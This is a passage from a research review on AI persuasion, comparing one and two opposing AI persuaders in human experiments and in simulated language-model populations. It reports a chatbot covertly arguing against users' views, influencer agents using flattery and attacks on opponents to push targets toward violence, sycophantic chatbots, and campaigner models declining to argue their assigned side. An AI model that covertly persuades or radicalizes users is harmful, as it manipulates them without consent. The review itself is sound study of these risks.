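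People's confidence also matched their accuracy better with two advisers than with one, although they were still overconfident. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after getting advice, confidence rose about twice as much with one adviser as with two.

The share of correct answers rose by seven percentage points in both groups of participants, from 64 to 71 percent among people with mainstream views and from 62 to 69 percent among sceptics. Hearing both sides did not make either group cling to its errors, contrary to what biased assimilation would predict.

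Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology. People who read a debate went from 41 to 58 percent correct, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51 to 49 percent. Some participants discussed a debate with one another afterwards, but their accuracy did not improve further.

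Both experiments used questions with a right answer and counted how many people found it, so they did not measure how widely opinions varied. If the facts favour neither side of a political dispute, two opposing AIs might offset each other more completely, as equally strong frames did in experiments with human arguments.

No published experiment seems to have exposed the same people to two opposed AI persuaders on a political issue and then measured the average, spread and certainty of their opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) comes fairly close. With 83 participants, it compared a chatbot that presented both sides with one that opposed the participant's view and one that reinforced it. The opposing chatbot shifted opinions most, even though participants trusted it less. One would expect this if arguments from both sides partly offset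 each other, but a single chatbot that presents both sides is not equivalent to two competing persuaders.

### Persuasion outside the survey

Researchers disagree about how much these effects matter outside experiments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Getting attention was also the main obstacle in Chen and colleagues' cost estimates, whereas Hackenburg's participants were paid to have their conversations.

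Velez and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2026 with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot with the usual features such as web search and paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified version, and some of them had the open conversation about basic income at the end.

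Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which could not be distinguished from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert shift would amount to 1 percentage point and the open one to 21.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform.

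Rarity does not fully explain the weak effect, because even among people who received a covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert arguments may have been too short to persuade, since a typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

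A swarm's agents could bring up politics more naturally than a chatbot can, since people often do so unprompted on social media. But most users would read only a sentence or two before scrolling on, which is more like the covert mentions than the long conversations in which AI persuades best.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This perception of bias could matter when AI persuaders compete. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that people are harder to persuade when they think an AI is politically biased, so each side would have a reason to expose the other's agents as partisan. Merely revealing that the agents are AI might not be enough, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages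 as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Letting people choose which AI they talk to may also change the effect on polarization. In the experiments where AI brought people closer together, researchers decided who would hear from the other side. Given the choice, people might prefer an AI that agrees with them and miss the arguments that would bring them closer to the other side. Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

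AI's persuasive effects fade, though not always completely. About a third of the shift in Lin's election experiments remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In Hackenburg's follow-up, a small part of the AI's effect on opinion remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

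Repeated conversations might make up for this, but fading limits their total effect. Suppose that each conversation moves a voter 3 points, a third of any shift survives each month, and the effects add up. With one conversation a month, the total shift would never exceed 4.5 points. If two equal and opposing campaigns kept this up and then one stopped, its 4.5 points would shrink to half a point within two months, leaving its rival ahead by about 4 points.

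## One persuader or two in a network of language models

Most experiments on people test one AI persuader at a time. Adding an opponent is easier when language models take the place of the public, because researchers can rerun the same population many times. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates small social networks this way, with one persuader in half of the runs and two opposing persuaders in the other half.

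### How the simulation works

In each run, agents spend ten rounds on a simple imitation of social media discussing a single policy statement, for example that governments should ban the sale of new petrol cars by 2035. One-sided runs have one persuader, who argues for the statement. Contests add a second, who argues against it. All the others are ordinary agents. The persuaders are committed agents because the researchers fixed their beliefs, but they write their own arguments and can adapt them to the responses they get.

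The experiment has 4,400 runs, covering every combination of the two kinds of run, five networks, four models and 55 statements, with each combination run twice. The networks come from Twitter and have 18 to 42 members. The researchers kept only the record of who followed whom. All the agents in a run use the same model, either GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are now well behind the best models.

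Persuaders act first in each round. Ordinary agents then read a feed of up to ten posts with recent replies, and may post, comment, repost, like, follow someone or do nothing. Posts by accounts they follow always qualify for the feed, and any other post has a 30 percent chance of qualifying. The affirmative persuader always has the most-followed account. Its opponent has an account some distance away in the network, so the contests are only roughly symmetric.

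After each round, the researchers ask every ordinary agent whether it believes the statement and offer seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Instead of taking a single answer, they read the probability p that the model gives to each one and calculate:

belief = (0·p₁ + 1·p₂ + 2·p₃ + 3·p₄ + 4·p₅ + 5·p₆ + 6·p₇) / 6

If the model gives 50 percent to "neutral", 30 percent to "lean to agree" and 20 percent to "somewhat agree", the belief is 0.62. This method picks up small shifts that a single answer would miss. But a belief of 0.5 can mean either firm neutrality or an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured this uncertainty separately in conversations between pairs of agents. The more uncertain an agent was,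 the more its next change of opinion tended to vary.

### Where the agents start

An ordinary agent's starting belief depends on its place in the network. The calculation models a message that starts at a persuader and hops at random along the links, with a 15 percent chance of returning to the persuader at each hop. The more often the message lands on an agent, the higher that agent's score for that persuader.

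In contests, an agent's starting belief is the affirmative persuader's score divided by the sum of the two persuaders' scores. An agent with scores of 0.03 for the affirmative persuader and 0.01 for the opposing one starts at 0.75 and is told in its instructions that it somewhat agrees with the statement. Agents close to the opposing persuader start out disagreeing, and many others start near 0.5.

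One-sided runs have only one score, which the researchers rescale so that the most distant agent gets 0.1 and the closest gets 0.9. Even the most distant agents are told only that they have no strong opinion yet. Unlike contests, one-sided runs therefore begin with no declared opponents of the statement.

### The average ends near the model's default view

Before the simulations, the researchers asked each model about each statement without giving it a role, a feed or a network. On a scale from 1 to 7, these default views average about 6 for statements on social values, such as legal abortion, and about 2 for statements on cultural norms, such as children always deferring to their parents.

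Average opinion generally moved away from the default and toward the statement when there was one persuader, but ended much closer to the default when there were two. The topic therefore predicted the result of a contest better than the persuaders' identities did.

Brockers and colleagues found a similar pull without any designated persuaders. They gave pairs of agents different opinions on 12 topics and let them talk for five rounds. In most of the six models they tested, the two opinions moved closer, usually near the model's default and within one or two exchanges. The default was generally the strongest influence, but in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models, the partner's opinion mattered at least as much. Agents based on these two models also changed their opinions the least.

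The two persuaders neutralized each other if the networks would have drifted to the default without them, but the study has no runs without persuaders to confirm this. The one-sided result is also uncertain, because instructions that describe agents as neutral or in agreement could raise the average above the default before the persuader posts anything. Still, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* gives independent reason to think a lone persuader could sway a network. It shows that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches how groups of language-model agents behave, and derives conditions under which stubborn, persuasive agents come to dominate the group's opinion.

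All the agents in a run share one model and therefore one default, so they converge when they return to it. People, however, have different predispositions, so a contest that returned each person to their own would leave them as divided as before.

### Back-and-forth movement

The average does not show how much individual agents moved. In one-sided runs with GPT-4o, 53.4 percent of ordinary agents moved at least 0.10 toward the statement and ended in favour of it, with a belief of 0.60 or more. In contests, 17.1 percent moved at least 0.10 away from it and ended opposed, with a belief of 0.40 or less. Regardless of how far they moved, 4.5 percent of agents ended opposed in one-sided runs and 25.5 percent did in contests.

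The most common path in contests was what the study calls a "tug of war". An agent on this path starts near neutral, changes direction at least twice and moves a total of at least 0.10 over the ten rounds. In contests, 57.8 percent of GPT-4o agents followed this path, about three times the share in one-sided runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, the share in contests was 69.6 percent. Part of the increase may come from the starting beliefs, since only agents that start near neutral can qualify.

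### Dense and sparse networks

One of the five networks is much denser than the others, with 65 percent of all possible links compared with 10 to 26 percent in the other four. The table shows the percentage of ordinary agents whose belief in the statement rose by at least 0.10.

| Model | One persuader, dense network | One persuader, sparser networks | Two persuaders, dense network | Two persuaders, sparser networks |
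|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 83 | 64 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 70 | 49 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 69 | 68 | 55 |

A lone persuader did worse in the dense network, while the affirmative side of a contest did better there. The researchers suggest that conversation among the other agents drowns out a lone persuader, but that in a contest the extra links reinforce whichever side gets ahead.

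The one-sided result has a simpler explanation. Starting beliefs depend on closeness to the persuader, and in a dense network almost everyone is close. Nearly all the agents there began in agreement, so agreement had little room to rise. The contests do not have this problem, but only one of the networks is dense, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to density.

### What one more post does

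To estimate the effect of a single post, the researchers counted how many posts by each persuader an agent saw in a round. They then used a regression to estimate the change in belief associated with one additional post, holding the other counts constant. They separately counted relayed messages, which began with a persuader but arrived through an ordinary agent on that persuader's side, for example as a repost or a quotation. The table shows the results for contests, in points on a 100-point scale.

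| What the agent saw | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative persuader, directly | +0.55 | +0.42 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Opposing persuader, directly | −0.69 | −0.55 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Affirmative persuader, relayed | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Opposing persuader, relayed | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.53 |

An agent saw each persuader's posts about 50 times in a run, so these small effects add up. The study's estimated totals are 16 to 26 points toward the affirmative side and 22 to 32 points toward the opposing side. Most of this cancels out. For a GPT-4o agent, one post from each side leaves a net change of −0.14 points, or about −7 points after 50 such pairs. The opposing posts may have had more effect because negative arguments carry more weight or because of how the researchers worded the statements, but the study did not test either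 explanation.

Relayed messages generally had much less effect. The effects of those from the opposing side added up to between 1.5 and 5.3 points over a run. But in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed opposing message was associated with as much movement as a direct one. The estimates for relayed messages are less reliable. The direct effects kept their signs in every version of the analysis, but the effect of relayed opposing messages lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for network and topic, and regained it when they also adjusted for each agent's previous belief.

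*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) also found that influence both spreads and decays as it passes through several agents. In the same experiments, models that reason explicitly before answering were harder to persuade away from their initial beliefs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not reason this way, so agents based on newer models may be harder to persuade.

All these estimates are correlations. An agent already moving toward a persuader might follow its account and so see more of its posts. In one-sided runs, many agents moved a long way, but the estimates were close to zero and their signs varied between models. Seeing more of the lone persuader's posts in a round was not reliably associated with a larger shift, which is another reason to doubt that the persuader caused all the movement.

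### The petrol-car ban

The study follows one statement in detail, about the proposed ban on new petrol cars. With one persuader, the agents were strongly in favour of the ban by the ninth round, and their messages clustered around a theme the researchers label "Consensus on Transition". With two persuaders on the same network, the messages stayed near the theme "Balanced Concerns" and beliefs remained mixed.

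Agents can show this pattern, which the study calls a "polarized hover", without being polarized. For climate statements in GPT-4o, the estimated effect of a direct post is +0.70 points from the affirmative persuader and −0.80 from the opposing one. Suppose an agent at 50 sees six affirmative posts and four opposing ones in one round, then four affirmative and six opposing in the next. Going by these two estimates alone, its belief rises by 1 point and then falls by 2. If the feed keeps alternating, the agent is at 45 after ten rounds. It never left the neutral range, but it moved 15 points in total and changed direction nine times, so it counts as a tug of war.

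Agents rarely showed such changes in their posts. Across the simulations, only 0.18 percent of ordinary agents' messages openly reversed a position, and 12.4 percent softened one. Competition also changed which appeals worked. In the GPT models, messages that tried to make the reader like the persuader were more common in successful one-sided runs, but they were associated with failure when persuaders competed.

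### Whether a second persuader polarizes the network

The researchers conclude that an opposing persuader can increase polarization instead of neutralizing the other's influence. Their results for the average, however, fit neutralization better, since contests ended near the default.

The evidence on spread is weak because the study does not report the variance, which can't be estimated well from the number of agents on each side. If a quarter of the agents are opposed and end at 0.35 while the rest end at 0.65, the variance is 0.07 after conversion to a scale from −1 to +1. If the same quarter ends at 0.05 and the rest at 0.95, it is 0.61.

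Part of the division is also present from the start, because agents near each persuader begin on its side. In the averaging model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each person's long-run opinion is a weighted mix of the committed agents' opinions. The formula for starting beliefs in contests produces a similar mix, so these simulations begin roughly where that model ends. With GPT-4o, about a third of the agents who ended opposed had not moved as much as 0.10 in that direction, so they must have started below the midpoint. The other two thirds moved at least that far, so starting beliefs do not explain the whole opposing camp.

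The researchers also tested whether network position decides which persuader wins. They replaced four statements with their negations and left the networks, agents and persuaders unchanged. They ran this test 32 times in all, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The table shows the average change in belief between the first and last rounds.

| Runs | Original statement | Negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two persuaders | +0.043 | −0.085 |
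| GPT-4.1, two persuaders | +0.093 | −0.141 |
| GPT-4o, one persuader | +0.056 | +0.008 |
| GPT-4.1, one persuader | +0.049 | −0.107 |

In contests, the affirmative persuader gained ground with the original statements and lost it with the negated ones, although it had the most-followed account both times. The claim it argued for mattered more than its place in the network, which fits the finding that contests end near the model's default. But the researchers assigned starting beliefs the same way in this test, so it can't show whether two camps would form in a population that started out well mixed. They leave that experiment to future work.

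Nasim and Fay, who did compare the variance with that of matched runs without campaigns, found that campaigns brought opinions closer together.

### Strengthening a belief that is already there

Two campaigns could also make people more committed to the side they are already on. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, measured commitment in conversations between two agents. The target agent played a person based on a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey. The influencer agent spent 30 turns trying to make one of the target's beliefs more extreme. The experiment used 3,309 targets and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

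In the approach that Seckin and colleagues call resonance, the influencer focused on a belief that the target had described as important, such as the value of a satisfying job. In the approach they call persuasion, it promoted the belief that the target cared about least from a list of ten, such as tea being more relaxing than coffee. Each approach had a control condition in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

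Every five turns, the target answered questions about six things:

- how important the belief was to it
- how warmly it felt toward the belief's supporters compared with its opponents
- how much money it would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would spend on it
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war for it

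The researchers then calculated how much more resonance achieved than persuasion:

difference = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap in warmth between supporters and opponents is 70 degrees with resonance and 45 in its control. With persuasion, the gap is 40 degrees, compared with 25 in its control. Resonance then widens the gap by 25 degrees and persuasion widens it by 15, so the effect of resonance is 10 degrees larger.

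Persuasion increased all six measures, though its effect on support for violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns. Resonance had a larger effect on all six, and its effect also spread to related beliefs. The targets' answers about the trivial beliefs stayed low, so the targets were not giving higher numbers to every question. A second small model, Qwen3 8B, also responded more strongly to resonance than to persuasion.

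Seckin and colleagues tested resonance with seven tactics, including flattery and emotional support. All of them worked better than neutral conversation, but none was best on every measure. Criticizing the belief's opponents, which rival swarms would have many chances to do, produced the greatest willingness to spend time on the belief and to accept violence.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to such a contest. It compares serious beliefs with trivial ones, and no influencer argued against something the target cared about, so it does not show that rallying supporters works better than converting opponents. The researchers also told the influencer to act as if it would give $10,000 a month and spend 80 hours a week on the cause, and targets may have picked up these extremes. Results for the question about war changed with its wording. Seckin and colleagues say that AI agents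 are not models of humans.

There is less evidence from people. In Lin's election experiment, the AI hardly moved voters who already backed its candidate, though it might still have made them more confident or committed. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a number rule with a chatbot's help. Those who used a standard GPT model grew an average of 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. The researchers warn that a chatbot can give people examples that fit their guess instead of ones that test it.

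If people responded as the simulated targets did, two swarms that each addressed their own side could radicalize the public without changing how many people were on each side. A poll that asked only whether people were for or against the proposal would show no change, even if people on both sides had become more willing to donate money or join a violent protest.

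## Equal-budget campaigns in a population of language models

Nasim and Fay ran two equal-budget campaigns on a population of language models and compared the results with matched runs without campaigns, to separate the campaigns' effects from baseline drift. Their study builds on an earlier one in which language models wrote the campaign messages, but each member of the public was represented only by a number.

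### Language models competing over numerical agents

In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) had two language models compete to influence 50 agents with opinions between −1 and +1. The Red model spread misinformation, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and the Blue model debunked it. At the start, 20 agents sided with Blue, 10 with Red, and 20 were neutral. The two models took turns addressing the whole network, and a third model judged how potent each message was.

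The agents also influenced their neighbours through a version of bounded confidence, in which an agent could influence a neighbour only if their opinions differed by no more than a threshold μ. The table shows approximate results after 100 rounds, with polarization measured by the variance.

| Threshold μ | On Blue's side | On Red's side | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% | 40% |
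| 0.7 | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% | 80% |

Polarization rose with the threshold μ. A higher μ lets agents respond to opinions further from their own, which researchers normally call openness. Qasmi and colleagues instead call μ "confirmation bias" and conclude that more of it polarizes a population. But more confirmation bias would mean a lower threshold, and the lowest threshold produced the least polarization.

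The update rule in the paper creates a bigger problem. When agent n influences its neighbour m, the neighbour's opinion O changes as follows:

new Oₘ = Oₘ + μ(Oₘ − Oₙ)

The usual rule has (Oₙ − Oₘ) in the bracket, which moves the neighbour closer. Suppose μ is 0.7 and an agent at 0.6 hears one at 0.2. The agent moves to 0.32 under the usual rule but to 0.88 under the printed one. The printed rule therefore makes agents move away from those who nearly agree with them and ignore everyone else. Because μ also sets the size of each step, raising it makes more pairs move apart, and by larger steps. Polarization could then rise with μ even without a campaign.

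The rule may be a misprint. If the simulation used the usual version, the campaigns could still explain the result. A campaign at +1 would reach only agents above 0.7 when the threshold is 0.3, but everyone above 0.1 when it is 0.9, so it could draw many more neutral agents toward +1. But the paper gives no equation for how a message's potency changes opinions and reports no runs without campaigns, so its results can't show whether the competition, the openness or the printed rule caused the polarization.

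The potency scores were also unreliable. When two judges rated the same messages, their average agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 across set-ups, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

Qasmi and colleagues also tested early spending. Blue sent messages that were up to 20 percent more potent for the first 20 rounds, which used up its resources faster. Its support peaked at 52 percent instead of 50 percent, a difference of one agent in 50. Polarization rose sharply during those rounds and then gradually fell. The paper describes a trade-off between quick gains and lasting influence. Nasim and Fay later tested this trade-off more thoroughly.

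### Thirty agents who write their opinions

In Nasim and Fay's simulation, the public consists of 30 language-model agents, each with an age, occupation, location, news habit and writing style. Each agent's opinion is a short text, which it rewrites every round after reading the opinions of four other agents and any campaign message it has received. Its starting opinion also partly influences each revision. All 30 agents use the same language model, which the paper does not name.

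The researchers assigned the starting attitudes, with more agents rejecting the claim than accepting it and the rest undecided. In a pilot, they let agents choose their own, but every agent hedged, leaving no disagreement to study.

A proponent argues that a claim is true, and a challenger that it is false. Each can deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, each to a randomly chosen agent, so an average agent hears from each side about eight times. Eight quiet rounds follow, to show whether the effects last. The campaigners see a few of the population's current opinions and can adapt their arguments, as a swarm would, but each side writes only one message per round and cannot choose who receives it.

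A single run contains 1,020 opinions from ordinary agents and at most 50 campaign messages, so a campaign can also spread through what its recipients write. After each run, a separate model scores every opinion from −1 to +1. A larger model gave similar scores to a sample of 320 opinions (a correlation of 0.93), but no people checked the scores.

The experiment has 992 runs covering eight claims. For each claim, the researchers ran the population with no campaign, with each campaign alone and with both. The runs they compare share the same networks, personas and starting attitudes, so differences in the average can be attributed to the campaigns. The table lists each claim, the population model's default stance on it, and whether the campaigners argued for their assigned side.

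| Claim | Status | Default stance | What the campaigners argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccination causes autism | False | −0.99 | Proponent opposed the claim in 97% of its messages |
| 5G networks harm health | False | −0.85 | Proponent asserted the claim in 7% and hedged in 55% |
| Approved genetically modified foods pose distinctive health risks | Mostly false | −0.75 | Both mostly argued their own side |
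| Remote work reduces productivity | Contested | −0.37 | Both mostly argued their own side |
| Social media is a principal cause of the rise in teenage mental-health problems | Contested | −0.16 | Both mostly argued their own side |
| Economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions | Contested | −0.05 | Both mostly argued their own side |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | Well supported | +0.20 | Challenger supported the claim in 22% |
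| Vaccination has greatly reduced childhood mortality | Well supported | +0.89 | Challenger supported the claim in 58% |

### Drift and convergence without a campaign

With no campaign, the average attitude drifted toward the evidence. It fell by 0.15 on the claim about MMR and autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim about vaccination and childhood mortality, although the starting attitudes were the same. It moved least on contested claims, shifting slightly toward rejection. When both campaigns addressed the MMR claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change in the average.

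Variance fell by 29 to 45 percent without campaigns, depending on the claim, and the size of the fall was almost unrelated to how far the average drifted (a correlation of 0.17).

On all eight claims, every campaign condition reduced the variance further than the matched runs without campaigns did, whether one side or both campaigned. Nasim and Fay argue that this happens because a campaign gives every agent it reaches the same argument, which moves the agents furthest from its position the most. For example, if every agent moves a tenth of the way toward +1, an agent at −1 moves by 0.2 and an agent at +0.8 moves by 0.02.

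They also tested populations divided into two communities, where links within a community were four times as likely as links between communities. In the segregated version, one community consisted almost entirely of agents who rejected the claim, while the other was mixed. The table shows the part of the total variance that comes from the gap between the two communities' averages. The rest comes from the spread within each community.

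| Claim | At the start | At the end, with no campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and emissions | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Vaccination and childhood mortality | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| MMR and autism | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Campaigns removed a further 0.05 to 0.08 in every case but one. When the challenger campaigned alone on growth and emissions, it removed 0.03. Variance within communities changed by at most 0.03, and usually by less than 0.01.

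For two communities of equal size, this part of the variance is the square of half the gap. On growth and emissions, the communities started 0.89 apart. By this formula, the gap shrank to roughly 0.7 without campaigns and about 0.5 with both campaigns. The two campaigns brought the communities closer but left most of the disagreement inside each one.

This agrees with the earlier calculation for two swarms and two communities, in which the division narrowed when both swarms reached everyone equally and widened when each swarm targeted one community. Nasim and Fay chose each campaign's recipients at random, so they tested only the case that should narrow the division.

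### What equal budgets did to the average

On the contested claims, each campaign alone moved the average in its own direction. When both ran together, the shift fell between the two separate results or near zero. The clearest case was social media and teenage mental health, where each side alone moved the average by about 0.05 and together they cancelled out almost exactly. These effects were small, since 0.05 equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average moved even less on remote work.

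Campaigns with equal budgets did not cancel out on the other claims. After the quiet rounds, every campaign condition had raised average acceptance of the two well-supported claims, and none had raised it for any of the three false ones. Acceptance of the claim about vaccination and childhood mortality rose by 0.21 even when the challenger campaigned alone against it.

This is partly because the campaigners refused to argue their side. On MMR, the proponent typically declined to argue that the vaccine causes autism and then debunked the idea, so the population heard two debunking campaigns instead of a contest. The campaigners here used Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.2 did much the same in the conspiracy experiments with people.

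Refusal can't explain the result for genetically modified foods, where both sides mostly argued as instructed. The proponent gained some ground, peaking around the fourth round, but had lost it by the end of the quiet rounds, while the challenger's gains lasted. The population leaned strongly against the claim by default, so the two campaigns faced very different tasks despite their equal budgets.

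### When to spend the budget

To study timing, Nasim and Fay used the claim about growth and emissions, on which the population drifted least. Each side spent its 250 deliveries early (rounds 1–9), late (rounds 17–25) or evenly over all 25 rounds, which gives nine combinations. The payoff is the average opinion after the quiet rounds minus the average in the matched runs without campaigns. The proponent tries to raise it and the challenger tries to lower it.

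The table shows the four combinations of early and late spending. Three values come directly from the paper, and the one marked "about" is derived from the paper's comparison of the four combinations.

| | Challenger spends early | Challenger spends late |
|---|---|---|
| **Proponent spends early** | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| **Proponent spends late** | about +0.09 | +0.03 |

Suppose both sides spend early. The proponent can raise its payoff from 0.06 to 0.09 by switching to late spending. The challenger would then also switch to late spending, which lowers the proponent's payoff to 0.03. The proponent would return to early spending and get 0.15, and the challenger would follow again. Because the proponent gains by avoiding the challenger's schedule and the challenger gains by matching the proponent's, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of schedules in which neither side can gain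 by changing only its own.

Each side would therefore want to be unpredictable. If these four values were exact and both sides randomized their choices optimally, the proponent would still gain about 0.08 on average. The payoff was positive in all nine combinations, so campaigns with equal budgets did not fully cancel out, even on a claim where the model's default was close to neutral.

These values are uncertain. Most combinations had only eight runs, and the margins of error range from 0.03 to 0.10, which is as large as many of the differences. When the researchers resampled their runs, 81 percent of the samples had no stable pair. The same pattern of early and late spending appeared with the claim about vaccination and childhood mortality, and in the segregated network. These repeats make it less likely that the pattern is due to chance, but they also had only eight runs per combination.

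Nasim and Fay then replayed the same deliveries to numerical agents with bounded confidence. Spending late was always the best choice for both sides, and two late campaigns cancelled out in the average opinion. Each delivery moved a neutral agent by 0.1, but agents also moved 30 percent of the way back to their starting opinion every round. Without their neighbours' influence, about 6 percent of a shift would remain after eight rounds. Late spending was still best when the researchers removed this return to the starting opinion, so fading alone does not explain its advantage.

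They attribute the different result in the language-model population to its agents reinterpreting messages in light of what they have already read and written, but they did not test this explanation separately. People may resemble the numerical agents more in one respect, since later messages in the framing experiments usually outweighed earlier ones that had faded. The language-model agents showed little fading on most claims during the quiet rounds.

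### Whether these agents can stand in for people

The best test of convergence compares models with human groups that had the same discussions. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after three rounds of writing short posts and chatting with each of the other members in turn.

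The researchers then made a "digital twin" of each participant from the person's demographic details, initial opinion and first post, and had the twins hold the discussion instead. The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinion within a group. The twins used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The last row shows results for the same model after further training on messages from other human groups.

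| Group | Change in private opinions | Change in public posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Digital twins | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Digital twins after further training | −0.06 | −0.11 |

People also moved closer together, but less than the models did, especially in their private opinions. Both tended to move toward their conversation partner's opinion, but the models did so more strongly. People were also more likely than the models to stay at the ends of the scale.

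This makes Nasim and Fay's figure of 29 to 45 percent a poor guide to how much disagreement would fall in a human public. The human groups are also an imperfect comparison, because they were small, met only once for about half an hour and faced no campaigners.

Besides the pull of the model's default view, Brockers and colleagues measured another bias that can distort a simulated debate, a tendency to agree with a statement however it is worded. This agreement bias was about as strong as the other agent's influence in Llama, but close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. A similar bias might have helped the proponent in Nasim and Fay's timing experiment. Repeating that experiment with the claim negated would test this.

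Training models differently can weaken their tendency to move toward a shared default. When Brockers and colleagues trained copies of another model, Mixtral, on Telegram posts with different views on climate change, the agents held more firmly to their assigned opinions. This result and the further training in *DEBATE* suggest that changing the model can preserve disagreement better than giving identical models different personas.

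A population of language models can also polarize instead of converging. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which 1,000 agents could choose whom to talk to and tried to persuade one another, with no outside campaign. At the start, 40 percent were neutral and most of the rest held moderate views. By the end, the neutral share had fallen to 22.5 percent on which party to support, 5.1 percent on banning abortion and 0.4 percent on gun control. Most agents had joined a left-leaning or right-leaning camp.

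As the camps formed, conversations within them grew to between 48.5 and 88.3 percent of all conversations, depending on the issue. Nasim and Fay's agents could not choose whom to read, since each one read the same four others throughout.

The left-leaning camp was larger at first, partly because right-leaning agents often wrote things that contradicted their assigned opinions. Piao and colleagues added a step in which agents checked their messages and opinions for consistency and rewrote any that conflicted. The two camps then became roughly equal in size. The researchers consider this more realistic, but the change also shows how much a simulated public depends on its instructions. A check that makes agents stick to their current opinions could itself help preserve the camps.

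*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can magnify or reverse a model's individual biases, or create new ones. These effects do not change in proportion to group size, so results from 30 agents can't simply be scaled up to a population of thousands.

Nasim and Fay present their findings as facts about artificial populations, not about people. Such populations matter in their own right because AI agents already talk to one another on platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. For human populations, the simulations are more useful for showing which conditions could change the result of a contest than for predicting how large that result would be.

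### Why two similar studies disagree about spread

Nasim and Fay found that campaigns reduce the spread of opinion, while *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* concludes that a second persuader can increase polarization. The studies differ in several ways that could explain their contrasting results.

| | *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | Nasim and Fay |
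|---|---|---|
| Contest compared with | One persuader | No campaign |
| Starting opinions in a contest | Mostly near neutral, with a group on each persuader's side | Deliberately spread out |
| Who starts on which side | Depends on closeness to a persuader | Random in the main experiment |
| Who receives a campaign's messages | Its followers, and others by chance | Randomly chosen agents |
| Evidence of division | Number of opponents and changes of direction | Variance |

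The same data could lead to opposite conclusions depending on the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance ends at 0.20 with no campaign, 0.10 with one and 0.15 with two. Two campaigns would seem to polarize the population compared with one, but to unite it compared with none. A lone persuader can pull everyone toward the same position, so adding an opponent may only restore some of the disagreement the first would have removed.

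Whether variance rises or falls also depends on starting opinions. If two campaigns leave half the agents at −0.3 and half at +0.3, the final variance is 0.09. That is an increase if everyone started at 0, and a large decrease if half started at −1 and half at +1. Nasim and Fay limit their conclusion to the scale and starting distribution they tested.

The studies also measure different things. An agent in a "tug of war" can end where it began and add nothing to the final variance. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* measures beliefs from answer probabilities, while Nasim and Fay score written opinions, which might miss shifts that agents don't express in writing.

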